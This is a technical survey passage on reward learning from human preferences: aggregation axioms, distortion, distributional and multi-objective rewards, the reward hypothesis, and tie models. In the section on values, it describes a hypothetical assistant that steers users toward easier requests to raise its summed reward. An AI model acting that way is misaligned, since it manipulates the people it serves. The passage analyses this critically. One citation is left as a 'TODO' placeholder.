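The groups disagree about every pair. The best-fitting rewards are 0.94 for a, 0.47 for b and 0 for c. These are proportional to length, so the fit puts a weight of 0.47 on length and none on accuracy. Suppose we add an almost identical copy of each response, with the copy of c shorter by 0.01 and more accurate by 0.02. Both groups prefer this copy to c, but its reward is about 0.004 lower.

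A difference of 0.004 is trivial. More seriously, a policy trained on this reward would write longer responses and largely ignore accuracy, which most labellers value and none dislike.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to an effective limit on the size of the weights. When labellers disagree, large reward gaps increase the loss, so the weights can't be scaled up to fit every comparison. Minimising the loss therefore favours pairs that are common or differ a lot. The pair on which everyone agrees differs so little that it hardly affects the loss.

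Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters have suitable limits. The counterexamples need only two features and three voters, but they use more responses as the model becomes more flexible.

Changing the data can help. For linear rewards and under some further assumptions, Hollender and Kraiczy recover Pareto optimality if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Real text would rarely provide such evenly spread comparisons, so the result mainly supports choosing pairs deliberately. Hollender and Kraiczy also mention that Procaccia and co-authors (2025) reweight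 the Bradley-Terry loss so that near-copies of a response do not distort the rewards.

Large groups of labellers rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore think of the voters as written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each of which favours one response in a pair. Unanimity is much more plausible among a few principles, and when they all favour the same response, a reward that favours the other is hard to defend.

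Another approach is to replace the loss. Ge and colleagues show that a rule that uses only the majority's choice in each pair cannot guarantee Pareto optimality for linear rewards. Their own rule fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it picks the response with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward can still place there. It never contradicts a unanimous preference, and it satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses linear programs instead. One of them also guarantees that a Condorcet winner comes first whenever the program has a solution. Both methods rank the responses but don't give the reward gaps that standard RLHF needs.

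### One labeller per pair

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that these failures matter less in practice because developers usually collect only one label per pair. Every observed win rate is then 0 or 1. If the data contain exactly one label for every pair of responses, a response's Borda score depends only on how many opponents it beat. A Condorcet winner beats all of them, so it gets the highest reward. Pairwise majority consistency also holds.

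But here only one person labels each pair, so that person's choice counts as the majority. Suppose we pick one of the five people at random to judge each pair in the earlier example, with a new pick for each pair. Response c, which most of the group prefers to either alternative, wins both of its comparisons in only 36% of datasets. Response a wins both of its comparisons in 40%, and the remaining 24% contain a cycle. The theorem guarantees that the reward follows the labels, but the reward may still not follow the opinions of the group the labellers came from.

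If several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest training on one label per pair, chosen by majority vote. An unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit then ranks responses by the number of opponents they beat, which is the *Copeland rule*. If every labeller provides a full ranking, the rule satisfies Pareto optimality and always puts a Condorcet winner first. In the example, it correctly picks c.

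Taking a majority vote among labellers discards the size of the majority, so a 51% preference counts as much as a unanimous one. It also removes the inconsistency between labels that the Bradley-Terry model uses to estimate reward gaps.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Checking a method against an axiom shows whether it can fail, but not how much utility is lost when it does. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure this loss in a 2025 paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment*. A method's *distortion* is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces. They assume that each labeller follows a separate Bradley-Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1. All labellers have the same consistency k, which multiplies utility gaps as in the model of Agnihotri and colleagues.

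For example, let k be 20. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer a to b by 0.05, and 30% prefer b to a by 1. If each group gets 0 utility from the response it likes less, the average utilities are 0.035 for a and 0.3 for b. The pooled labels still favour a, 51% to 49%. A policy that always produces a therefore achieves less than an eighth of the possible average utility. Higher consistency makes this worse, because labellers with a slight preference then vote almost as reliably as those with a strong one.

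Gölz and co-authors prove that the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about k, even without a KL penalty. If the policy also has to stay close to a reference policy, the distortion can grow exponentially with k or have no upper limit, depending on how the developer samples pairs. A Nash policy guarantees a distortion of at most about k/2, the best any method can guarantee from comparisons. These are worst cases, and a developer can't tell from the comparisons alone whether a dataset is close to one.

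### Finer representations and more disagreement

Real reward models score an embedding of a response, so they must give the same reward to any two responses with the same embedding. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate this limitation from disagreement between labellers. They start from the *excess loss*, the amount by which a reward model's average loss exceeds that of a model that knows every pooled probability. It splits exactly into two parts:

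excess loss = E[ KL( p ‖ p̃ ) ] + E[ KL( p̃ ‖ σ(Δr) ) ]

Here p is the pooled probability for a pair of responses, p̃ is the average of p over all pairs with the same embedding, and Δr is the reward gap. The first part, the *embedding loss*, measures the information the embedding discards. The second part, the *agreement cost*, measures how far the averaged probabilities are from those implied by the rewards.

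In the cycle with probabilities of 2/3, the embedding loss is zero if the embedding distinguishes all three responses. The best reward model then gives them equal scores, and the agreement cost is 0.057 per comparison. If the embedding can't distinguish a from c, p̃ is 1/2, because a beats b two thirds of the time and c beats b one third of the time. Equal scores fit this perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero, but the embedding loss rises to 0.057 and the total stays the same.

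Dong and colleagues prove that the embedding's squared error in predicting pooled probabilities can only shrink as the embedding distinguishes more responses, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They tested this on simulated labellers, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and people's judgments of chatbot dialogues. As they increased the number of embedding dimensions, the squared error fell and the agreement cost rose, and their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number. They observed the same pattern with DPO.

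For the jokes and sushi, the researchers derived each person's comparisons from their own ratings or ranking, so no individual had cyclic preferences. Any cycles must have come from pooling different people's comparisons. But a rising agreement cost does not prove that cycles existed, because it includes every departure from the Bradley-Terry model, and preferences with a clear order can also depart from it.

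The results are also a weak reason to prefer a coarser embedding. If a finer embedding keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, an unrestricted reward model can reproduce the coarser model's scores without using the extra detail, so refining the embedding cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. If the loss is lowest at an intermediate dimension, there must be another cause, such as inexact fitting, limited data or restrictions on the rewards.

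### Finding groups in the labels

Anonymous pairwise labels are not enough, in general, for a developer to identify groups of labellers with different preferences. Suppose half the labellers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for responses a, b and c, and the other half have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. For every pair, the two groups' preferences cancel, so each response wins 50% of the time. A population that is indifferent between all three responses produces the same win rates. The developer cannot distinguish the two populations however many labels they collect, and the same problem exists with any number of responses.

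Asking labellers to pick the best of three responses can distinguish an indifferent population from a divided one. An indifferent population picks each response a third of the time. In the divided population, b is everybody's second choice. Under the logistic model, labellers in both groups pick b only 24.5% of the time, and the population as a whole picks a and c 37.8% of the time each. About a hundred answers would usually reveal the difference. Full rankings contain even more information, because the divided population produces the orders a, b, c and c, b, a more often than the other four.

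Three-way questions help because they reveal several of one person's preferences at once, and linking pairwise labels by labeller does much the same. In the divided population, 30% of labellers prefer both a to b and b to c, compared with 25% in the indifferent one. So a developer can keep asking about pairs, but has to record who answered and ask each person more than one question. The inference still depends on the noise model, since how often people choose one response could also change when the other two are very similar.

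### Rewards that allow for disagreement

*Distributional preference learning*, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, does not need to know who gave each label. It replaces the single score of each response with a probability distribution over scores. In one version, the distribution is normal, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s that the network predicts for each response. The preference probability is then

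P(a over b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. The spread is supposed to represent disagreement, not a shortage of data, so it can remain large even with unlimited labels.

The researchers tested the method on a public Anthropic dataset in which half the labels mark the more helpful response and the other half mark the less harmful one. The data given to the reward model didn't include which criterion a labeller had used. The researchers then gave the model pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful content, and counted how often it scored the harmful response above the safe one. The cautious versions in the table use the 1st percentile of each distribution as the score instead of the mean.

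| Reward model | Labels | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

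The improvement comes from the cautious score. When scored by the mean, both distributional models preferred harmful responses more often than the ordinary reward model did. The spread also helped detect the mixture of questions. In the normal version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the combined data.

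Caution suits this dataset because a response that is helpful but dangerous is usually a bad choice. Caution would be the wrong remedy for the Pell Grant example, because the value of that information also varies greatly between users and a cautious score would penalise it further. The method also assumes that the scores of different responses vary independently, and it can't detect groups whose differences don't show up in pairwise labels. With the two opposed groups above, equal scores with no spread would fit the labels perfectly.

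A *mixture* of reward models gives each group its own reward function. Chakraborty and co-authors fit such a mixture in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Their algorithm alternates between assigning each labeller to the reward model that best explains their answers and refitting each model to its assigned labellers, so it needs several answers from each person. They then train the policy to maximise the expected reward of the worst-off group, a *max-min* objective. They report that win rates improved on those from a single reward by more than 16% on average and by more than 33% for minority groups, without a loss for the majority.

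Even a perfect mixture leaves open how to weigh the groups. In the first two-group example, 60% of labellers preferred a by 3 and 40% preferred b by 10. If each group's less preferred response is worth 0 to it, four possible objectives give these results, without a KL penalty:

| Objective | How often the policy produces a | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
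| Pooled Bradley-Terry reward | 100% | 3.0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Highest average utility | 0% | 0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Max-min | 77% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| In proportion to group size | 60% | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

The max-min policy mostly produces a, because the group that prefers a gains less from its favourite and needs to see it more often to catch up. If a developer rescales both groups' utilities to run from 0 to 1, the max-min policy produces each response half the time. The right scale can't be determined from the labels alone. Max-min also doesn't weight groups by size, so a group of 1% would have as much influence as one of 40%.

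Proportional methods use group sizes instead and do not need a common scale of utility. Kim et al. (2026), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose one with an adjustable trade-off between proportional representation and choosing the Condorcet winner, and test it on recommendation tasks and language models. Proportionality makes sense when the groups differ in taste, but if they disagree about a fact, the model would give the wrong answer in proportion to the share of people who believe it.

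## Rewards added up over time and goals that conflict

A single reward can be hard to find even when people don't disagree. If one labeller has settled preferences over finitely many behaviours, with no cycles or ties, some score puts those behaviours in the right order. But reinforcement learning normally needs a more specific kind of score, built from a reward for each step that the agent adds up over a run and averages over random outcomes.

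### The reward hypothesis

The claim that such rewards can express every goal is called the *reward hypothesis*. In Richard Sutton's 2004 wording, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal".

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes the different claim that intelligence and its associated abilities arise in the service of maximising reward. For example, a squirrel that acts only to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. The claim could be true even if rewards could not express some goals, so it does not settle whether a reward can represent a labeller's preferences. On that question, Silver and colleagues say only that a scalar reward can represent many goals, including weighted combinations of objectives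 and different attitudes to risk.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which preferences the hypothesis covers. They start from preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over histories of observations and actions. Lotteries are needed because a policy rarely guarantees one particular history. Their first four conditions are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

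- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the labeller prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone comparing a funny but slightly cruel eulogy with a kind but dull one may do neither.
- *Transitivity*: a labeller who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. Some of Tversky's participants broke this axiom when they chose between gambles.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which one the labeller prefers. A limit on average damage can break this.
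- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. A labeller who would accept no risk of injuring a child, however small, for the sake of a tidier table breaks this.

A limit can make preferences violate independence. Suppose a developer wants the table-clearing robot to clear as many objects as possible while breaking at most half a cup per day on average. A careful policy clears 6 objects a day and breaks nothing. A hasty one clears 10 and breaks one cup, which is over the limit, so the developer prefers the careful policy. Now suppose the robot is switched off on half of all days, whichever policy it has. The hasty policy then breaks an average of half a cup per day, which the limit allows, and clears 5 objects to the careful policy's 3, so the developer now prefers the hasty policy.

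Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each history can be assigned a number, its *utility*, such that the labeller always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Utility measures strength of preference without relying on inconsistent choices. If a labeller is indifferent between b and a lottery with an 80% chance of a and a 20% chance of c, then b's utility lies 80% of the way from c's to a's.

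A reward model instead sets the gap between two answers by how consistently labellers prefer one to the other, and RLHF then averages these rewards as if they were utilities. In the earlier medical example, comparisons with the clean answer gave a penalty of 4.6 for a typo and 2.2 for a wrong dose. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose in half its answers therefore has a slightly higher average reward than one that makes a typo in a quarter of its answers. Hardly any labeller would choose the first chatbot over the second.

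### One number per step

A utility belongs to a whole history. A developer can always divide it into steps by giving each step the change in utility that it causes, but this reward may depend on everything that happened before. A *Markov* reward depends only on the latest observation and action. For such a reward to exist, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Put the same step t in front of two possible futures, A and B. Then

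u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · ( u(A) − u(B) )

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. A shared first step can shrink the difference between two futures, but it cannot enlarge or reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if some reward r gives

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every history h, with the empty history at zero. The discount factor may differ from step to step.

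A promise can violate the fifth condition. If the robot has promised the last clean cup to Ann, giving it to her is better than giving it to Ben, but if it has promised the cup to Ben, giving it to him is better. The ranking of the same two futures therefore depends on the first step.

This condition probably fails more often than the others, because many ordinary tasks depend on what happened earlier, but a developer can fix this by adding memory. Continuity is less doubtful than it sounds, since people who say that no convenience justifies a risk to a child still drive their children to restaurants. Completeness is the hardest to defend, because a labeller can understand both options and make no mistakes, yet judge that neither is better and that they aren't equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode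 only goals that never leave two options incomparable in this way.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, approach the question from the side of the developer, who has a task in mind and needs a reward for it. They define a task in three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies;
- an order over policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
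- an order over trajectories of a fixed length, which may also be partial.

For each kind, they prove that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. In a domestic version, a robot puts a fork or a knife to the left of a plate, then a fork or a knife to the right. The owner wants one of each and does not mind which goes where. If the robot's state records only the side it is working on, the values of the two acceptable policies are

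V(fork, knife) = r(left, fork) + γ r(right, knife)

V(knife, fork) = r(left, knife) + γ r(right, fork)

The two unacceptable policies, with two forks or two knives, use the same four rewards as the two acceptable ones, so the values of each pair have the same sum. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, the unacceptable ones must have it too. The acceptable policies can't both be better than both unacceptable ones either, because their values would then have a larger sum.

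The same problem affects learning from comparisons. Suppose the owner always prefers a correct setting to a wrong one and compares every such pair equally often. The partial return model, which adds up a reward for each step, fits these labels best when a fork and a knife earn the same reward on each side. It then predicts 50% for every comparison, even though the labels are consistent and a single score per finished setting would rank every pair correctly.

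The developer could instead reward only a fork on the left and a knife on the right, which would satisfy the owner. But if a child has already put a knife on the left, the robot will add a second knife on the right. The limitation therefore matters most when the solution that the developer rewarded is unavailable.

Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. For all three kinds of task, they give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. A developer has to know the environment to use it. Even if each of several environments has a suitable reward, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

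### The price of memory

The robot needs only one extra bit of memory to lay the table correctly. If its state when it sets the right side also records what it put on the left, the developer can reward it for choosing the other item.

Memory can also help with attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to take another 0 or 1. Its score is the average total minus k times the variance. If it always takes 1, it scores 1.5 − 0.25k. If it takes the opposite of what it first received, the total is always 1, so it scores 1, which is higher than 1.5 − 0.25k when k is above 2. No Markov reward can make this the only best policy unless the state includes the first amount. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the condition on time and suggest enlarging the state, which is enough to produce the right policy. But a variance penalty also violates independence,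 so no reward reproduces the agent's preferences between all lotteries.

In general, a reward that may depend on the whole history is very hard to learn. With ten possible combinations of observation and action at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps, and the learner would see almost none of them twice. Dueling RL avoids this by scoring whole trajectories on a few known features, but someone has to choose the features, and the learner still has to work out which steps earned the score. As a compromise, *reward machines* store only the facts about the past that affect the reward.

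A chatbot's state is the entire text so far, so it includes the relevant history. The examples from Abel and colleagues are therefore a more serious problem for robots than for single chat answers.

### Help, harm and vector rewards

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied to Silver and colleagues that an agent with several conflicting objectives should receive a *vector reward*, with a separate number for each. Their mathematical objection is to combining objectives in a fixed weighted sum. Suppose a developer can choose between three policies for a chatbot:

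| Policy | Help | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses most requests | 0 | 10 |
| Answers with precautions | 4 | 4 |
| Answers everything | 10 | 0 |

If help has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, then for every w the middle policy scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5. The middle policy therefore never scores highest, although neither alternative is better than it on both objectives.

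If only averages matter, the developer loses nothing, because choosing at random between the two extremes gives an average of 5 on both objectives. But random choice doesn't serve users who want a moderate answer every time. A single number can still select the middle policy if it is not a weighted sum. For example, the smaller of the two scores is 4 for the middle policy and 0 for the others. In a task with many steps, however, the smaller of the two totals is not a sum of rewards for individual steps, so the agent would again need memory.

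A weighted sum also cannot express a limit. Suppose one way of answering has a help score of 2 and never causes harm, while another has a score of 7 and causes harm in 5% of conversations. The developer accepts harm in at most 1%. The best policy within that limit uses the riskier way in a fifth of conversations, for an average help score of 3. Now let the reward be the help score minus λ times the percentage of conversations that cause harm. If λ is below 1, the agent always chooses the riskier way, and if λ is above 1, it never does. If λ is 1, every mixture scores 2, so the reward does not distinguish the mixture the developer wants from the others.

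The KL penalty of standard RLHF smooths out this jump. With β = 1 and a reference policy that uses both ways equally often, λ = 1.28 produces the right mixture. But if further training raises the help score of the riskier way from 7 to 12, the policy with the same λ uses it 97% of the time and causes harm in 4.9% of conversations. With a fixed λ, a large enough gain in help outweighs the penalty for harm.

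An absolute priority for safety is even harder to express as a scalar reward. A large enough penalty works if the list of outcomes is fixed and there is no uncertainty. Under uncertainty, a robot that loses 1,000 points for an injury would still accept any injury risk below 0.4% to clear four more objects at one point each. Constraints and absolute priorities both violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so a defender of the reward hypothesis has to say either that they are not rational goals or that people do not really have them.

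Vector rewards can express some of these goals without memory. For the place setting, one reward could count forks and another could count knives, and the goal would require at least one of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of Markov rewards that characterises it.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, and that its developers can see which trade-off caused a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a single reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels preferred harmful responses far more often than a model trained on harmlessness alone. Separate rewards avoid this problem, but the developer then has to decide how to combine the scores.

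The doctoral thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) develops MOPO, an algorithm for language models that maximises one objective and keeps the others above thresholds that the developer can adjust. In the example above, the developer would enter the 1% limit directly, and the algorithm would have to adapt when the riskier answers became more helpful. Agnihotri tested MOPO on a chat assistant and on summaries of Reddit posts, with up to three objectives, and reports that it scales to models with several billion parameters. The developer still has to choose the thresholds, and the algorithm can enforce them only as accurately as its rewards measure harm. Rubric-based training usually adds up its criteria before the policy learns from them, so a fixed weighting has the same limitations there.

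### Whether every choice implies a ranking

A defender of scalar rewards can reply that the developer still has to deploy one policy. Whoever picks it has ranked it above the others, and a ranking of finitely many policies can always be written as one number per policy.

This is correct if the developer's choices from different sets of policies are consistent. Even then, the number is assigned to a whole policy, and it need not be an average over histories or a sum over steps. For example, a developer who maximises help within a limit on harm ranks policies consistently but violates the independence axiom. The reply therefore shows that a developer who uses vector rewards must still make a final decision, but not that a reward model could represent that decision.

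A single choice is also weak evidence of a preference. Someone who has to pick one of two eulogies before a funeral may pick at random, so the choice does not show that that eulogy was better.

### Values without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and argue that preferences are a poor stand-in for values. A preference records only that one option is better, not the reasons behind it, for example that one answer is more honest and the other kinder. A learner that does not know the reasons may generalise badly to new cases. Sometimes the reasons have no common scale. In one of their examples, a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The options may be neither better or worse than each other nor equally good, since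 a slightly higher salary abroad would not settle the choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap*, and they cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 in which people had incomplete preferences.

A one-bit answer hides such a gap. Suppose a labeller chooses an honest answer over a kind one 50% of the time, and a slightly improved version of the honest answer over the original 95% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the improved version should also beat the kind answer 95% of the time. But if the two values have no common scale, the labeller may still choose the improved version over the kind answer only about 50% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity in the same way as the nearly identical medical answers did. Comparisons alone cannot show whether a labeller has incommensurable values or just finds similar responses easier to compare.

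The main argument that rational people must have complete preferences is a *money pump*, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from a 2022 book by Gustafsson. Someone who holds the improved honest answer might swap it for the kind one, since neither is better, then swap that for the original honest answer for the same reason, and end up with something worse than they started with. Thornley and Petersen replied in 2023 that a person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. Such a person might swap the kind answer for the original honest one at the start, but not after giving up the improved version. No fixed ranking of the three answers explains both decisions, so this is also a counterexample to the claim that every sensible chooser has a fixed ranking.

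Another reply is that a reward function can treat honesty and kindness as separate features and learn how people trade them off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this has merit, but it assumes that a trade-off always exists. They accept that assumption for narrow tasks, where people are usually willing to make trade-offs. Their objection is therefore strongest for general-purpose assistants, which they would rather align with agreed standards for an assistant's role. They also concede that any alternative must be compact enough to learn, since a long list of comparisons would give little guidance in new situations.

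An assistant can also influence the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences during the interaction, so a high satisfaction score does not distinguish an assistant that respected its users from one that changed what they wanted.

Adding rewards up over time makes this worse. Suppose an assistant averages 9 points on simple requests and 5 on difficult ones. On any single request, it earns the most by answering well, but over a whole day it earns more by persuading the user to ask only simple questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose preferences that are complete for any given sequence of requests but do not rank one sequence against another. The assistant would then have no reason to steer the user towards easier requests, though it remains unclear how to build such preferences into a large system.

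## Repairs that keep a single score

Besides a hidden score for each response, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that labellers always name a winner, that they choose between exactly two responses, and that a logistic curve turns reward gaps into probabilities. A developer can drop any of these three assumptions and still give every response a single reward. Doing so doesn't help when values lack a common scale, but it can considerably change the fitted reward gaps.

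### Ties

Labellers often find two responses equally good. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) report in *TODO* that 29.4% of the votes are ties in a public dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave both responses the same score in 17.0% of pairs. Developers commonly discard such pairs or mark one response as "chosen" anyway.

Two classical models treat a tie as a third possible answer. Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that a judge cannot perceive very small differences, so they added a threshold α:

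P(a over b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) − α )

P(b over a) = σ( r(b) − r(a) − α )

The remaining probability is that of a tie. Davidson (1970) instead kept Luce's choice axiom, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. With strengths u, this gives

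P(a over b) = u(a) / ( u(a) + u(b) + 2ν√(u(a)u(b)) )

and the same formula with 2ν√(u(a)u(b)) on top for a tie. Among decisive answers, the odds of a against b are still u(a) to u(b), which is not true of the Rao-Kupper model. Both models reduce to Bradley-Terry if the extra parameter is zero, and both ask the labeller only for permission to say "equal".

Suppose 30% of labellers call a pair a tie. The table shows the reward gap that each method infers from that pair alone.

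| Prefer a / tie / prefer b | Ties broken at random | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 65% / 30% / 5% | 1.39 | 1.78 | 2.56 |

For a single pair, Davidson's model gives the same reward gap as discarding the ties would. In the first row, with β = 0.5 and a reference policy that produces both responses equally often, the trained policy would produce response a 78% of the time with coin flips, 80% with Rao-Kupper and 86% with Davidson. So the choice between the two tie models can matter more than the choice between Rao-Kupper and a coin flip.

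Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) derive the general formula for the middle comparison in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. If labellers follow the Rao-Kupper model but have to name a winner, and they flip a coin whenever they would have called a tie, a Bradley-Terry fit always underestimates the gap. Their formula implies that small gaps shrink by a fraction equal to the square of the tie rate among equally good responses. A tie rate of 30% shrinks them by 9%, and a rate of 50% shrinks them by 25%.

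This result depends on labellers flipping a coin when they perceive a tie. In the random-utility version of the Rao-Kupper model, a labeller perceives the gap plus logistic noise and calls a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than α. If labellers who have to choose follow that small difference instead of guessing, their answers fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the estimated gaps don't shrink.

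Chen and colleagues built each tie model into DPO and tested both versions on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, worsened the results. With the same tied pairs added, the new versions did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference policy. On held-out pairs, with β = 0.1, the Rao-Kupper version correctly classified 72% of ties and 75% of clear preferences, compared with 33% and 87% for ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs.

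Guo and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with the Rao-Kupper formula. The table shows how often Mistral-7B picked the preferred response in test pairs without ties.

| Training data | DPO | Rao-Kupper version |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

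Ties made DPO less accurate on both datasets. They helped the Rao-Kupper version only on Chatbot Arena, whose labels come from people. With 1,500 test pairs, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the evidence that ties add useful information is weak.

A cruder method counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* reports that earlier chatbot rankings did this. The method breaks the assumption that every outcome is a win or a loss, but *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that it can work well for estimating strengths. Both this method and Davidson's model match each option's expected points to its actual points, with half a point for a tie, so if labellers compare all pairs equally often, they rank the options in the same order and differ only in the gaps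 between them. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that Davidson's model fit significantly worse than half-wins and two other simple rules, though it used data on the performance of algorithms rather than human preferences.

### Other link functions

A more general model keeps the score and leaves the curve open:

P(a over b) = F( r(a) − r(b) )

F can be any increasing function with F(−g) = 1 − F(g), so that swapping the options swaps the probabilities. Normal noise gives Thurstone's model. Another choice is a logistic curve with a fixed rate ε of flipped labels:

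P(a over b) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ( r(a) − r(b) )

Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of a labelling mistake approaches zero as the gap between the two rewards grows. One repair is to add a constant probability ε that the labeller presses the wrong button, however obvious the answer. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to ε = 5%. This change also limits the effect of a single mistake. If the current rewards put one response ahead by 5 and a label contradicts them, the gradient has size 0.99 under Bradley-Terry but only 0.24 with ε = 2%. The labellers' task doesn't change, but the developer needs to estimate ε, for example from questions with known answers.

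The three curves agree closely on difficult comparisons and diverge on easy ones. In the table, the normal curve is scaled as before to match Bradley-Terry at a gap of 1.

| Observed win rate | Gap, logistic | Gap, normal | Gap, logistic with 2% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.08 | 2.40 |
| 97% | 3.48 | 3.05 | 4.55 |

Every column has the same order because F(g) is above one half exactly when g is positive. So if a common curve exists and there are enough labels, a developer who keeps the best of several responses can ignore the curve's shape.

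The trade-off between reward and the KL penalty depends on how the model links rewards to preferences. Suppose a response wins 97% of its comparisons with an alternative that the reference policy produces 50 times as often. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds in favour of the better response by about 32 under the logistic curve, 21 under the normal curve and 95 under a model that allows for flipped labels. The trained policy would still usually produce the worse response under the first two models, but under the third it would produce the better response about twice as often as the worse one.

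Developers could also learn F from the data. Chawla and colleagues did something similar when they fitted an increasing but otherwise free curve to differences in Borda score. Learning F requires the same responses to appear in many comparisons. If a beats b as often as b beats c, the two reward gaps are equal under any common curve, and enough such overlaps determine the relative sizes of all the gaps. If each response appears in only one comparison, stretching the rewards can compensate for any change in the curve.

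Even perfect knowledge of the relative gaps does not determine the overall scale, which Bradley-Terry also leaves undetermined, so a developer has to choose β by examining the trained policy.

### More than two responses

Labellers can also rank a whole list. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on:

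P(a, then b, then c) = u(a) / (u(a) + u(b) + u(c)) · u(b) / (u(b) + u(c))

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.665 × 0.731, or 48.6%. A ranking of three responses can carry up to 2.6 bits. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses per prompt, then split each ranking into pairs for training. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends Davidson's treatment of ties from pairs to choices among several items.

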